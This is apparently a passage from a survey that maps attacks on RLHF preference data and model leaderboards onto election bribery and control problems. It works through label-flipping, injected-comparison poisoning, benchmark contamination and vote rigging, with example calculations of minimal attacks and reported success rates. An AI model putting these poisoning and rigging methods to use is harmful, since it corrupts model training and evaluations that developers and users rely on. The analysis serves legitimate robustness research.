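| Briber | Whoever pays raters or alters labels | One payment may buy a few labels or all of a rater's work |

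### The attacks as decision problems

Each feedback problem has four inputs: a set of comparisons with a record of who made each one, a training procedure, a set $W$ of outcomes the attacker would accept, and a budget $k$. The problem is to decide whether some attack within the budget makes training produce an outcome in $W$.

- Label flipping: can the attacker succeed by reversing at most $k$ labels? This corresponds to microbribery.
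- Rater corruption: can the attacker succeed by rewriting all the labels of at most $k$ raters? This corresponds to bribery.
- Rater addition: the input also contains a pool of possible raters, with the labels they would give. Can the attacker succeed by adding at most $k$ of them? This corresponds to control by adding voters.
- Rater deletion: can the attacker succeed by removing at most $k$ raters and all their labels? This corresponds to control by deleting voters.

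The usual bribery problem is slightly too strict because it requires each vote to be a ranking, and a corrupted rater's labels do not have to form one. Faliszewski and colleagues also studied a version that fits better, in which voters have preference tables and one payment lets the briber rewrite a voter's whole table. They proved that this version is still NP-hard under Copeland voting.

The right pool for the addition problem depends on the attack. A pool with fixed ballots describes a campaign to recruit real people who hold a certain opinion. Someone who creates false identities can also choose their labels, so the pool should contain every possible ballot as many times as the budget allows. Injecting single comparisons has no exact counterpart in the standard list, because an added voter has an opinion about every pair of candidates.

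The set $W$ is where feedback attacks differ most from election attacks. In a constructive attack that promotes one response, $W$ contains all outcomes in which that response has the highest score, and in a destructive attack it contains all the others. Yang and colleagues aim at a whole policy, and look for the smallest number of flips that reaches it:

$$\min_{x\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \big\|\pi_{\hat\theta(x)}-\pi^\dagger\big\|_1\le\varepsilon$$

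Here $x_i=1$ means the attacker flips label $i$, $\hat\theta(x)$ is the parameters DPO learns from the altered data, and $\pi^\dagger$ is the target policy. The left side of the constraint is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in the learned and target policies, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest total difference the attacker will accept. If the number of flips is capped at $k$, this becomes the label-flipping problem above, where $W$ is the set of policies within $\varepsilon$ of the target.

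An attacker who only wants to make the model worse can also use this form by choosing a suitably bad target. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) sets the target by reflecting the parameters that honest training would produce across those of the reference policy. An attack that reaches this target moves the parameters as far from the reference as honest training would, but in the opposite direction. The problem is constructive even though the attacker's purpose is destructive, because the attacker has to reach one particular outcome.

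The matching election problem also depends on who chooses the labels to flip. Kusaka and colleagues describe their attacker as an annotator, who can set labels but cannot change the prompts or responses. If the annotator could change only their own labels, the attack would be manipulation, because the dishonest voters would be fixed in advance. But the paper's optimisation problem lets the attacker flip any label in the dataset at the same price, as a microbriber would. The minimum cost it calculates is therefore a lower limit for a real annotator, who may not have received the most useful comparisons.

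Prices are harder to set. A rater might accept a small payment to favour longer answers but demand much more to approve a dangerous one. Faliszewski and colleagues noted in 2006 that a voter's price might likewise depend on the change the briber wants, and that it was unclear how to write such a price list compactly. The feedback papers mostly avoid the issue by counting flips.

Checking an attack also takes more computation than in an election. Anyone can recount the Borda points after a proposed bribe, but checking a proposed set of flips requires retraining the model. Yang and colleagues keep the problem well defined by studying policies with a simple mathematical form and adding a penalty that gives the loss exactly one minimum. For voting rules learned from data, An and Du suggest measuring how often attacks succeed when the number of dishonest voters or changed votes is limited. This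 gives a success rate on typical inputs rather than an answer for each input.

### Ten raters and three responses

Suppose ten raters each judge every pair of three responses, A, B and C, to a single prompt, producing 30 labels. Five of the raters rank the responses ABC, four rank them BCA, and one ranks them ACB. The Borda count gives A 12 points, B 13 and C 5, so B wins. But A is the Condorcet winner, because six raters prefer A to B and six prefer A to C. B has more points because nine raters prefer B to C.

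A Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order, with scores of about 0.44 for B, 0.29 for A and −0.73 for C. Every pair has ten labels, so the data meet the Borda theorem's condition that all pairs appear equally often. The pairs still appear equally often after an attacker flips labels or corrupts, adds or deletes whole raters, so counting Borda points is enough to find the best attacks.

An attacker who wants A to win alone can do it with one action of any kind:

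- Flip the label of a BCA rater who prefers B to A. A then has 13 points and B has 12.
- Corrupt a BCA rater, who now reports ACB. A has 14 points, B has 11 and C has 5.
- Add an ACB rater. A has 14 points, B has 13 and C has 6.
- Delete a BCA rater. A has 12 points, B has 11 and C has 4.

The single flip leaves the rater preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Microbribery allows this cycle, but swap bribery requires every ballot to remain a ranking. Under that rule, one swap of neighbouring responses can at most tie A with B, so the attacker needs two. A developer who checked each rater's labels for cycles could notice the single-flip attack, but only if the same rater had judged all three pairs.

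The flip also swaps the fitted scores of A and B. If $\beta = 0.1$, honest training multiplies the odds of B over A by about 4.3 relative to the reference policy, while training after the flip divides them by about 4.3. Changing one label in 30 therefore changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 18. We could not see the size of this change by looking only at which response wins.

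Making C win is much harder. The three responses have 30 points in total, an average of 10, and C has only 5. C can be the sole winner only if it finishes above the average, so the attacker has to more than close this five-point gap. Different attacks close it at different rates.

Flipping a label gives C at most one point and leaves the average score unchanged, so five flips can at most bring C into a tie, and C needs six to win alone. Corrupting a rater gives C at most two points, so two corrupted raters are not enough. Three are enough, because if three ABC raters report CAB instead, C has 11 points, B has 10 and A has 9. This attack changes two labels for each rater, six in total, so it also wins with the fewest possible label flips. The attacker could instead flip one label from each of six raters and leave their other two labels unchanged.

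Each ballot adds three points across the three responses, so an added rater can give C two points but also raises the average by one, and the gap closes by only one point per rater. Six additional raters are enough. If three report CAB and three report CBA, A ends with 15 points, B with 16 and C with 17.

Deleting raters cannot make C the sole winner. No rater ranks C first, so none gives it more than one point, which is the average on any ballot. C therefore cannot score above the average, as a sole winner must, whichever raters remain. Recruiting any number of real people who hold one of the same three rankings fails for the same reason. To make C win by adding raters, the attacker needs either people with a different ranking or false identities.

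| Attack | Election problem | A wins alone | C wins alone | C wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip labels | Microbribery | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Corrupt raters | Bribery | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Add raters | Adding voters | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Delete raters | Deleting voters | 1 | impossible | 8 |

In the last column, if the attacker deletes everyone except one BCA rater and the ACB rater, each response has two points and C shares first place. Deletion therefore works only if a tie counts as a win. This matters less in training, where two responses with equal scores keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy and a small further change can break the tie.

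### A case with a proof: training on benchmarks

One kind of attack in machine learning translates exactly into an election problem. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who train a model on the questions of a benchmark, a collection of tests for comparing models. A leaderboard combines the results on many datasets into one ranking. The paper treats each model as a candidate and each dataset as a voter whose ballot ranks the models by score. A developer who trains a model on one of the datasets is then bribing that voter.

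The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Training on the chosen datasets never lowers the target model's scores on them and does not affect other models.
- The target model's scores on all other datasets stay the same.
- Each dataset has a fixed price, which does not depend on how far the target rises.
- Training on a dataset can bring the target to first place on it.
- The leaderboard uses only the order of the models on each dataset, and moving a model up on one dataset never moves it down overall.

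Under these assumptions, training on a dataset moves one candidate up on one ballot and leaves the others in the same order, as shift bribery does. Moving the candidate to the top costs no more than moving it up one place and cannot hurt, so the developer may as well do that. Every choice of datasets then produces the same ballots as bribing the corresponding voters, at the same total price, so the two problems have the same answer for every input. Theorists call this version shift bribery with all-or-nothing prices. The three corrupted raters who made C win in the earlier example fit this version too, since they moved C to the top and kept A above B.

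Gordienko and colleagues use this identification to apply an existing theorem. Shift bribery with all-or-nothing prices is NP-hard under the Borda count, even if all prices are equal, so choosing which datasets to train on is also NP-hard. The same holds for mean win rate, a common leaderboard rule that scores each model by the share of models it equals or beats, averaged across datasets. When there are no ties, mean win rate ranks models in the same order as the Borda count.

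They also calculated how many datasets a developer would need to train a model on to reach first place on two real leaderboards. One had results for 22 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and the other had results for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. They took each model in turn as the target and assumed that training it on a dataset would give it a perfect score on that dataset. The table shows the median number of datasets needed.

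| Leaderboard rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of scores | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The arithmetic mean and the median use the scores themselves, so attacks on them do not match shift bribery exactly. Under the arithmetic mean, the developer's best attack is simply to train on the datasets with the most room for improvement until the target model catches up with the leader. Models near the top need far fewer datasets than the typical model. If trained on at most five MMLU subjects, 14% of the models could reach first place under the arithmetic mean and 5% under mean win rate.

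NP-hardness did not protect these leaderboards. Although finding the smallest attack under mean win rate is NP-hard in general, Gordienko and colleagues found it for every target with standard optimisation software. The large number of datasets that a typical model needed for a successful attack did protect the leaderboard under that rule. The researchers acknowledge that their figures make attacks look easier than they may be, because leaked test questions may improve a model only partly and may make it worse on other tasks.

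### How much of this holds for RLHF

No published work appears to prove a comparable equivalence between attacks on RLHF in general and control or bribery, but one follows directly from the Borda theorem in a restricted case. Suppose there is one prompt with a fixed list of responses, every rater judges every pair, the reward model can give each response any score, and the attacker's only goal is to make a particular response score highest. The scores follow the Borda order before and after the attack, so a set of label flips succeeds exactly when the same microbribes succeed under the Borda count. The same reasoning covers corrupting, adding and deleting whole raters.

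The benchmark proof assumes that training on one dataset does not change the results on any other. The general case seems to be harder because a reward model shares its parameters between prompts, so flipping a label on one prompt can change the order of responses on another. The attacker is then changing many elections at once, and the effects depend on how the model represents text.

Wojtowicz and colleagues link RLHF to a different voting rule, random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the responses. If people always choose the response they prefer, and each person provides the same share of the labels on every query, RLHF has the same expected effect as a random dictatorship. Their paper is about participants who misreport their own preferences, but the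 result also implies that an attacker who controls 5% of the labels on every query controls 5% of the expected effect. The attacker doesn't need to overturn a majority or cross a threshold, which is the hard part of most election problems. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who turned instances of RLHF into elections, also studied raters who act for themselves rather than an outside briber.

Yang and colleagues come closest to a general theory of label flips, though they don't use elections. For the policies they study, flipping a given label changes the gradient of the DPO loss by the same vector whatever the current policy is. The attacker has to pick labels whose vectors add up to a target, which is NP-hard in general. If every response has its own parameter, the vector for one flip has only two non-zero entries, one for each response in the comparison, and the flip is equivalent to moving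 one Borda point between them. When responses share features, each vector can have many non-zero entries, and a flip that moves one entry of the sum toward the target may move another away from it.

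## Changing existing labels: how hard the best attack is to find

Label flips are a good test of whether computational hardness can protect rater feedback, as Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick hoped it would protect elections. Researchers have analysed these attacks mathematically and tried them on real models. The mathematical results seem to disagree. Yang and colleagues describe finding the smallest successful set of flips as NP-hard, while Kusaka and colleagues solve what looks like the same problem with ordinary optimisation software.

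### Flips as numbers that must add up

Yang and colleagues study log-linear policies, which represent each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a fixed list of numbers, its features $\psi(x,y)$. The probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}$, and training changes only the parameters $\theta$.

For comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other one. Let $t_i = \beta\, d_i\cdot(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$ be the preferred response's current lead, where $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the parameters of the reference policy. A flip changes the comparison's contribution to the gradient of the DPO loss as follows:

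$$-\beta\,\sigma(-t_i)\,d_i \quad\longrightarrow\quad +\beta\,\sigma(t_i)\,d_i$$

The difference is $\beta d_i$, because $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$ for every $t$. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every flip before training starts, and the effect of several flips is the sum of their individual effects.

Training ends where the gradient is zero. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the honest loss at the attacker's target parameters, and let $v_i=\beta d_i$. A set $F$ of flips reaches the target exactly when

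$$\sum_{i\in F} v_i = -g^\dagger$$

Suppose that the only feature is the length of a response, on a scale from 0 to 1. In five comparisons, the raters preferred the longer response, and the differences in length were 0.31, 0.27, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.09. Let $\beta=1$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}=0$, and let the loss include a penalty of $\theta^2/2$. Honest training gives $\theta\approx 0.51$, so the model favours longer responses. An attacker who wants to remove nearly all of that preference might aim for $\theta\approx 0.038$, where the honest gradient is −0.50. The differences in the flipped comparisons must then add up to 0.50. The attacker could flip the three comparisons with differences of 0.23, 0.18 and 0.09, but flipping the two with differences of 0.27 and 0.23 achieves the same result with one fewer flip.

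This is the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. A list of 500 numbers has more than $10^{150}$ subsets, and the problem is NP-hard. Any list of positive numbers can appear as margins after scaling, and any total can appear as a target gradient because the penalty makes the gradient take every value as $\theta$ varies. A fast method that always found the right flips would therefore also solve subset sum.

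With a single feature, the best attack is hard to find only if the margins have many digits. If they have two decimal places, 500 comparisons can produce at most about 50,000 different totals, and a computer can list them all. An attacker who accepts a small error can round the margins and do the same.

With more features, the problem is hard even when the numbers are small. An example is the exact-cover problem from the proof about approval voting, where the chosen three-item sets must contain every item exactly once. Each item becomes a feature, and each set becomes a comparison whose two responses differ equally in that set's three features and in no others. If the target requires the same shift in every feature, finding the right flips means finding an exact cover.

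If every response has its own parameter, flipping a label only moves one Borda point from one response to the other. The fewest flips the attack needs can then be found in polynomial time by solving a minimum-cost flow problem, as in the algorithm for microbribery in Copeland elections. When responses share features, a flip is more like buying a whole ballot, because the attacker cannot choose its effects separately.

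### How few flips could be enough

Yang and colleagues also proved limits that hold however much computing power the attacker has. They assume that no list of features is longer than 1 as a vector, so a single flip can move the gradient by at most $2\beta$. An attacker who accepts an error of $\varepsilon$ in the gradient then needs at least

$$|F| \ \ge\ \frac{\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

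flips. In the length example, the bound is 0.25, so it proves only that the attacker needs at least one flip, when the true minimum is two. The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so for a given target the gradient usually grows with the dataset. The bound then amounts to a minimum share of the labels, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not make that share larger.

Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller $\beta$ makes each flip weaker. This effect cancels in most of the gradient, which contains the same factor $\beta$, but not in the penalty for leaving the reference policy. A small $\beta$ therefore mainly protects against targets far from that policy.

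A sharper limit takes account of the directions in which flips push. Let $B$ be the length of the longest vector $v_i$. Let $\mu$, the coherence, be the largest overlap in direction between any two of the vectors, from 0 for right angles to 1 for parallel lines. No set of $K$ flips can succeed if

$$\big(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon\big)^2 > B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big)$$

Suppose the attacker must move the gradient ten times as far as the strongest flip can. If all the vectors are at right angles, this takes at least 100 flips, because most of each push is in a direction the attacker does not need. If they can all point the same way, ten may be enough. Yang and colleagues measured the coherence of two sets of 401 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. It was 0.81 in a random set and 0.26 in one they chose for its variety, for which the formula gives minimums of 12 and 19 flips.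 Repetitive data can make a model easier to attack even when the best attack is hard to compute.

### Allowing a label to change by a fraction

Kusaka and colleagues let each label take any value between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that a rater prefers the first response. They keep the features fixed and assume that training finds the exact minimum of the expected loss. In the notation used above, and with the penalty left aside, their problem is

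$$\min_{x}\ \sum_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i v_i=-g^\dagger,\qquad 0\le x_i\le 1$$

The equation is the one that Yang and colleagues use, except that $x_i$, the share of label $i$ that the attacker flips, can be any value from 0 to 1, not only 0 or 1. This makes the problem a linear program (a linear objective with linear constraints), which is solvable in polynomial time.

In the length example, the best fractional attack flips all of the 0.31 comparison and 70% of the 0.27 one, for a total of 1.7 flips, compared with 2 when only whole labels can be flipped. If ten raters had judged each comparison, the attacker could come very close to this by flipping ten labels on the first comparison and seven on the second. With one rater per comparison, the attacker has to round 70% up to a whole flip. The total then overshoots to 0.58, and the trained model slightly favours shorter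 responses.

The two results are therefore compatible. The fractional problem is easy to solve, and its answer is a lower limit on the cost of a real attack. The hard part is turning that answer into whole labels while still hitting the target exactly. Rounding need not affect many labels, though, because a linear program of this kind always has a best solution with no more fractional labels than features.

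The same equation explains why attacks need fewer flips when there are many comparisons for each feature. The labels affect the fitted scores only through one total per feature. If there are far more labels than totals, many patterns of labels produce the same scores, and the attacker can pick the one that needs the fewest flips. In the length example, this is how two flips could replace three. If there are fewer comparisons than features, usually only one pattern gives the right totals, so the attacker has no choice. Kusaka and colleagues also proved that adding features to a fixed reward model never reduces the number of flips needed to reach a given target.

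Training usually changes the features as well. Kusaka and colleagues showed that, in the worst case for the developer, the new features might leave the attacker only one equation to satisfy instead of one per feature. The attack could then require very little change to the labels, but the attacker could not be sure of success, because several reward functions would fit the altered labels equally well and training might not find the one the attacker wants.

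### Attacks that use simple rules

The first experiments with label flips on language models did not look for an optimal attack. *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RankPoison, a method for making a model write longer answers without making it noticeably less safe. Companies commonly charge for language models by the amount of text, so longer answers can cost users more. RankPoison flips labels where raters had preferred the shorter answer. It favours pairs with a large difference in length, and avoids those where a reward model trained on honest data gives the two answers very different quality scores.

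Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on labels marking which of two answers was less harmful. They flipped 5% of the labels and compared the result with training on the unflipped labels, and with random flips among pairs in which the raters had preferred the shorter answer.

| Training data | Average answer length (tokens) | Longer than the honest model's answer | Harmful answers |
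|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | 63 | n/a | 7.4% |
| 5% random flips | 74 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% flips chosen by RankPoison | 86 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

The choice of labels mattered, since the same number of flips had more effect on length and did less damage to safety. Without the quality check, the attack made 82.4% of answers longer, but 16.7% of answers were harmful. With 1% of labels flipped, neither method made half of the answers longer, and RankPoison needed at least 3%. Wang and colleagues also tried to confine the effect to questions beginning with "How". For those questions, 70.2% of answers were longer than the honest model's, compared with 54.4% for other questions. They acknowledge that an attacker would have trouble getting the honest reward model that their method relies on.

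*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who wants to promote or demote particular responses, as in constructive and destructive bribery. The attacker may pay raters or join them, and can flip only a limited number of labels. The paper describes finding the best flips as a combinatorial problem with a second optimisation inside it, because each candidate attack changes what the reward model learns. It tests two approximate methods. The first treats the labels as continuous, follows the gradient and rounds at the end. The second flips the labels of comparisons whose responses resemble the target response.

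Wu and colleagues' most striking result was on a safety reward model built from LLaMA-7B and trained on about 30,000 comparisons. The attack aimed to promote the response that the model trained on the original labels scored lowest. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, roughly 90, made the poisoned model score that response at least as high as every other response in the test. The gradient method needed too much computation for a model of this size, so they used the simple rule. They attribute the result to the data, in which the same or very similar responses appear in many comparisons. They ran this experiment only once because it took so much computation.

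They also trained a policy with the poisoned reward model and checked how often it chose a randomly selected target response. Without an attack, it did so less than 1% of the time. With 1% of the labels flipped, the figure was 93%, and with 5% it was 99%. RankPoison had failed at 1%, but it was designed to change the model's answers to all prompts, a much broader goal than promoting one response.

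The attacks were less reliable outside language. In three simulated robot tasks, the gradient method was the most effective, although the simple rules did about as well when the attacker could flip only 1% to 5% of the labels. With 10% of the labels flipped, the success rate was about 90% on one task but just over 50% on the other two.

Kusaka and colleagues later measured how many flips an attacker wastes by using a simple rule. They started from the labels RankPoison would flip, which made up 5% of each dataset, and used the linear program to look for a smaller set of flips with the same effect on the reward model. They then trained three language models with DPO on data altered by the original and reduced attacks. The table lists the results by the number of comparisons per feature. Extra length is measured against the answers of an honestly trained model.

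| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Reduction in flips | Extra length, RankPoison | Extra length, reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
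| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The savings increase with the number of comparisons per feature in every row, as the theory predicts. There were no savings on a third dataset, Social-Reasoning-RLHF. Kusaka and colleagues used 80% of its 3,820 comparisons for training, or 3,056, which is just below the 3,072 features of the smallest model.

The reduced attack did not always keep its full effect. With Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, it lost about half of the extra length, far more than the statistical error. Rounding may be part of the reason, since RankPoison flips about 8,000 labels in that dataset and the best fractional solution could have up to 3,072 fractional labels to round. Training may also have contributed, because it changed the whole model, while the linear program assumed that the features would stay fixed. For the two Llama models on the same dataset, the measurements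 are too noisy to show whether the effect shrank.

### Whether hardness protects the developer

In *Using Complexity to Protect Elections*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010) argue for relying on computational hardness as a defence against manipulation. Every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences, but a rule might still make a successful misreport too hard to find. They write that complexity "may truly be the shield against election manipulation", and recommend treating a rule's computational strengths as one consideration among many when choosing it.

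An attacker who does not know every vote may face an even harder problem. Dey (2016), in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, proved that manipulation becomes intractable under many common voting rules when the manipulators know only part of the other voters' preferences. Bribery is also intractable under many rules for a "frugal" briber, who can bribe only certain voters. Dey also found that manipulation is computationally easy to detect afterwards in some cases where it is hard to carry out.

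The argument about information is relevant to feedback. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features of every response, and Kusaka and colleagues assume access to the full set of labels, but a paid rater normally sees neither. This protection depends on the developer keeping the data secret, so it disappears when the data are public, as they are for PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. An attacker who does not know the developer's model can also plan the attack on a substitute, as Wu and colleagues do in this case.

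The main objection is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Faliszewski and colleagues raise it themselves, with an example from a different problem, finding the winner under a rule Lewis Carroll proposed in 1876. Carroll's winner is the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring names on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Finding this winner is NP-hard, and amounts to finding the cheapest swap bribery for each candidate when every swap has the same price. Yet simple algorithms find the winner in nearly all elections if the ballots are random and the number of voters is much larger than the square of the number of candidates. Real ballots are not random, so the example shows only that hard instances can be rare.

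Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that hard instances may be rare for label flips too. They took 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data, picked seven at random, and set the target to the result of flipping them. A greedy method, which picks one flip at a time, found the right seven among about 100 million possible sets in about 0.14 milliseconds. A lattice-based method took 0.69 seconds. When they trained policies on the data, the attacked policy was about 19 times as far from the honest policy as from the target.

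This is weaker evidence against the shield than it seems. With 768 features per comparison, the vectors for 50 comparisons are normally linearly independent, so ordinary linear algebra would also have found the only possible answer. The same is true of the larger test by Yang and colleagues, which had 401 comparisons and ten planted flips. The problem gets hard when there are more comparisons than features, which is also when a developer has enough data to train a good reward model. These experiments do not test that case. Planting the flips also guaranteed that an exact solution existed, whereas a real attacker may have a target that no set of flips can produce exactly.

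More importantly, the policies trained on the greedy method's choices in the larger test were still close to the target, even though the method often chose some wrong labels, especially when many comparisons were similar. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of training data, which lets different sets of flips produce similar policies. In the length example, an attacker who flips the comparison with the largest margin and then the one that best fills the remaining gap gets 0.31 and 0.18, a total of 0.49 instead of 0.50. The trained parameter is then about 0.047 instead of 0.038. Honest training gives 0.51, so few attackers would care about the difference.

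Hardness therefore protects much less when the attacker needs only a good result. The theorems concern hitting a target within a small error, or doing so with the fewest flips. Someone who wants longer answers, or wants one response to score above the rest, will accept a huge range of policies and can make a few unnecessary flips. Kusaka and colleagues report that on HH-RLHF, replacing the simple rule with the linear program reduced the share of flipped labels from 5% to about 3.5% at best. If 3.5% were the true minimum, hardness would have made the attacker flip about 40% more labels than necessary but would not have prevented the attack. The true minimum could be much lower, because the linear program only looks for smaller sets of flips that reach the reward function RankPoison happened to produce. Some other reward function might lead to equally long answers with fewer flips.

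Defenders of the shield can reply that simple rules come with no guarantee. The lattice method's error can grow exponentially with the number of comparisons in the worst case, and the guarantee for the greedy method covered only one or two flips in the larger real-data test. RankPoison also failed at 1%, and an attack on 10% of the labels failed on two of the robot tasks. These failures have two possible explanations, and telling them apart would require solving the hard problem of finding the best attack. Perhaps no set of flips of that size would have worked, in which case the model was protected by the number of labels an attacker would need to change. Or perhaps a successful set existed and the methods missed it, as the shield argument predicts.

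Exact planning is even harder with large neural networks. Yang and colleagues show that the effect of flipping a label in these networks depends on the current parameters, so the attacker's sum is valid only near the target, and training may end somewhere else. Yet Wu and colleagues needed only a simple rule to make LLaMA-7B, one such network, favour a chosen response, so the difficulty of computing the best attack was a poor indicator of how vulnerable the model was.

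This difficulty also affects developers who want to know how much corruption a dataset can withstand. They have to calculate or estimate the margin of victory, which is the smallest number of flips that changes the outcome. An attacker needs only one set of flips that works, but a developer has to rule out every set of a given size. The lower limits from Yang and colleagues and the linear program from Kusaka and colleagues can show that an attack needs at least a certain number of flips without finding the best attack. Both apply to one target at a time, however, and a developer rarely knows which target an attacker has chosen.

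## Adding and removing feedback, raters and candidates

An attacker who flips labels is limited to the developer's existing comparisons, while one who uses control can add or delete comparisons and responses. For training data, researchers have mainly studied additions. Most of the evidence on other kinds of control comes from public leaderboards, where people vote on pairs of language models.

### Injecting comparisons into training data

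*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds comparisons to an honest dataset so that training produces a policy of the attacker's choice. The attacker knows the dataset, the reference policy and the training method, and can find pairs of responses whose features differ by any desired amount. Because the attacker can choose this difference, adding a comparison can affect training much more than flipping an existing one.

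In the earlier example about response length, the attacker needed two flips to remove nearly all of the model's preference for longer responses. One injected comparison has the same effect if its label favours the shorter response and the two responses differ in length by 0.98 on the scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference among the honest comparisons was 0.31. If the dataset contained each honest comparison ten times, the attacker would need 11 injected comparisons or about 19 flips.

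For a reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum of features, Nika and colleagues proved that the attacker never needs more than

$$\left\lceil \frac{\lambda\,\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2n\,\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.278} \right\rceil$$

injected comparisons. Here $n$ is the number of honest comparisons, $\omega^\dagger$ is a set of weights that leads to the target policy, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty on large weights. The number 0.278 is the strongest pull that one injected comparison can have along $\omega^\dagger$. It occurs when the preferred response leads by about 1.28 under the target scores. With a smaller lead, the responses are too similar to pull hard, and with a larger one, the label is too predictable.

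The number given by the formula grows in proportion to the dataset. Yang and colleagues describe it as the number of comparisons an attacker needs, but the theorem only proves that it is enough. Nika and colleagues also proved a lower limit for DPO, but it shrinks as the dataset grows and eventually becomes useless, because some honest comparisons may already push towards the target. In the length example, the number needed must grow in proportion to the dataset because every honest label pushes away from the target.

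The upper limit can also be very loose. If $\omega^\dagger$ has length 1 and the penalty is small, the formula gives about seven injected comparisons for each honest one. An early experiment, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), succeeded with far fewer, although its goal was broader than reaching one exact policy. The aim was to make a model mention a particular name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. The experiment added 2,000 comparisons to 44,000 from HH-RLHF, and 3,500 to 349,000 from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). The table shows how often, averaged over six names, the reward model preferred a response with the wanted mention to the one people had originally preferred.

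| Dataset and wanted mention | Honest reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, favourable | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| HH-RLHF, unfavourable | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| SHP, favourable | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| SHP, unfavourable | 67.4% | 88.5% |

The effect was smaller on SHP, partly because the honest reward model already tended to prefer these responses, which another language model had written. The poisoned reward models were as accurate as the honest ones on ordinary comparisons, at about 72%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the attack.

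Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained a language model by having it write 32 answers to each prompt and tuning it on the one with the highest score. After three rounds, they counted 18 of 24 attacks as successful because the mentions the attacker wanted had become more common and appeared in at least 10% of answers. Favourable mentions were easier to produce. On HH-RLHF, they appeared in at least 95% of answers for all six names, while some attacks aimed at unfavourable mentions produced them in 3% of answers or fewer.

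The attack did not rely on a hidden trigger in the prompt. It affected two stages of training, because the injected responses were also among the examples used to fine-tune the model before the reward model was used. When a clean reward model selected among the poisoned model's answers, the selected answer rarely contained the mentions the attacker wanted unless most of the answers did. Taking the data for the two stages from different sources would therefore weaken the attack. The models were small by current standards, with 3 billion parameters for the reward model and 11 billion for the language model.

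In election terms, this attack adds both candidates and votes, because most of the injected comparisons contain a response that no honest rater has seen. It resembles the combined attacks that Faliszewski and colleagues studied, except that each new vote compares only two candidates.

### Adding votes to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Leaderboards like this rank finished models rather than train them, but Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes with the same loss that developers use for reward models, so a vote moves the scores in the same way. The main difference is that each model on a leaderboard has its own score, based on thousands of votes, while a reward model scores all responses with shared parameters, and each response may appear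 in only one comparison in its training data.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. An obvious attack is to vote for the target model whenever it appears. This wasted almost every visit, because the site had more than 190 models at the time and a given model appeared in only about 1% of new pairs. Min and colleagues showed that votes on the other pairs can also help the target by changing its rivals' scores.

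A vote that leaves out the target can help it more than a vote in its favour. In the earlier example with ten raters, B has 13 Borda points, A has 12 and C has 5. An attacker who wants A to win can add two single votes for A over B, or two for C over B, which lower B's score. Votes for A over C have much less effect because the scores already predict that A will usually beat C, so the attacker would need six of them.

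In the simulations, the attacker added 20,000 votes, about 1.2% of the total. The table shows how many places the target rose. The ranges cover different versions of each attack.

| Conditions | Attacker uses only the target's pairs | Attacker uses every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows which models are answering | about 4 | about 10 |
| Attacker cannot identify the models in half of the pairs | 0 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
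| Target never appears | −3 to 0 | 5 to 6 |
| Other users add 100,000 honest votes | 2 to 4 | 8 to 10 |

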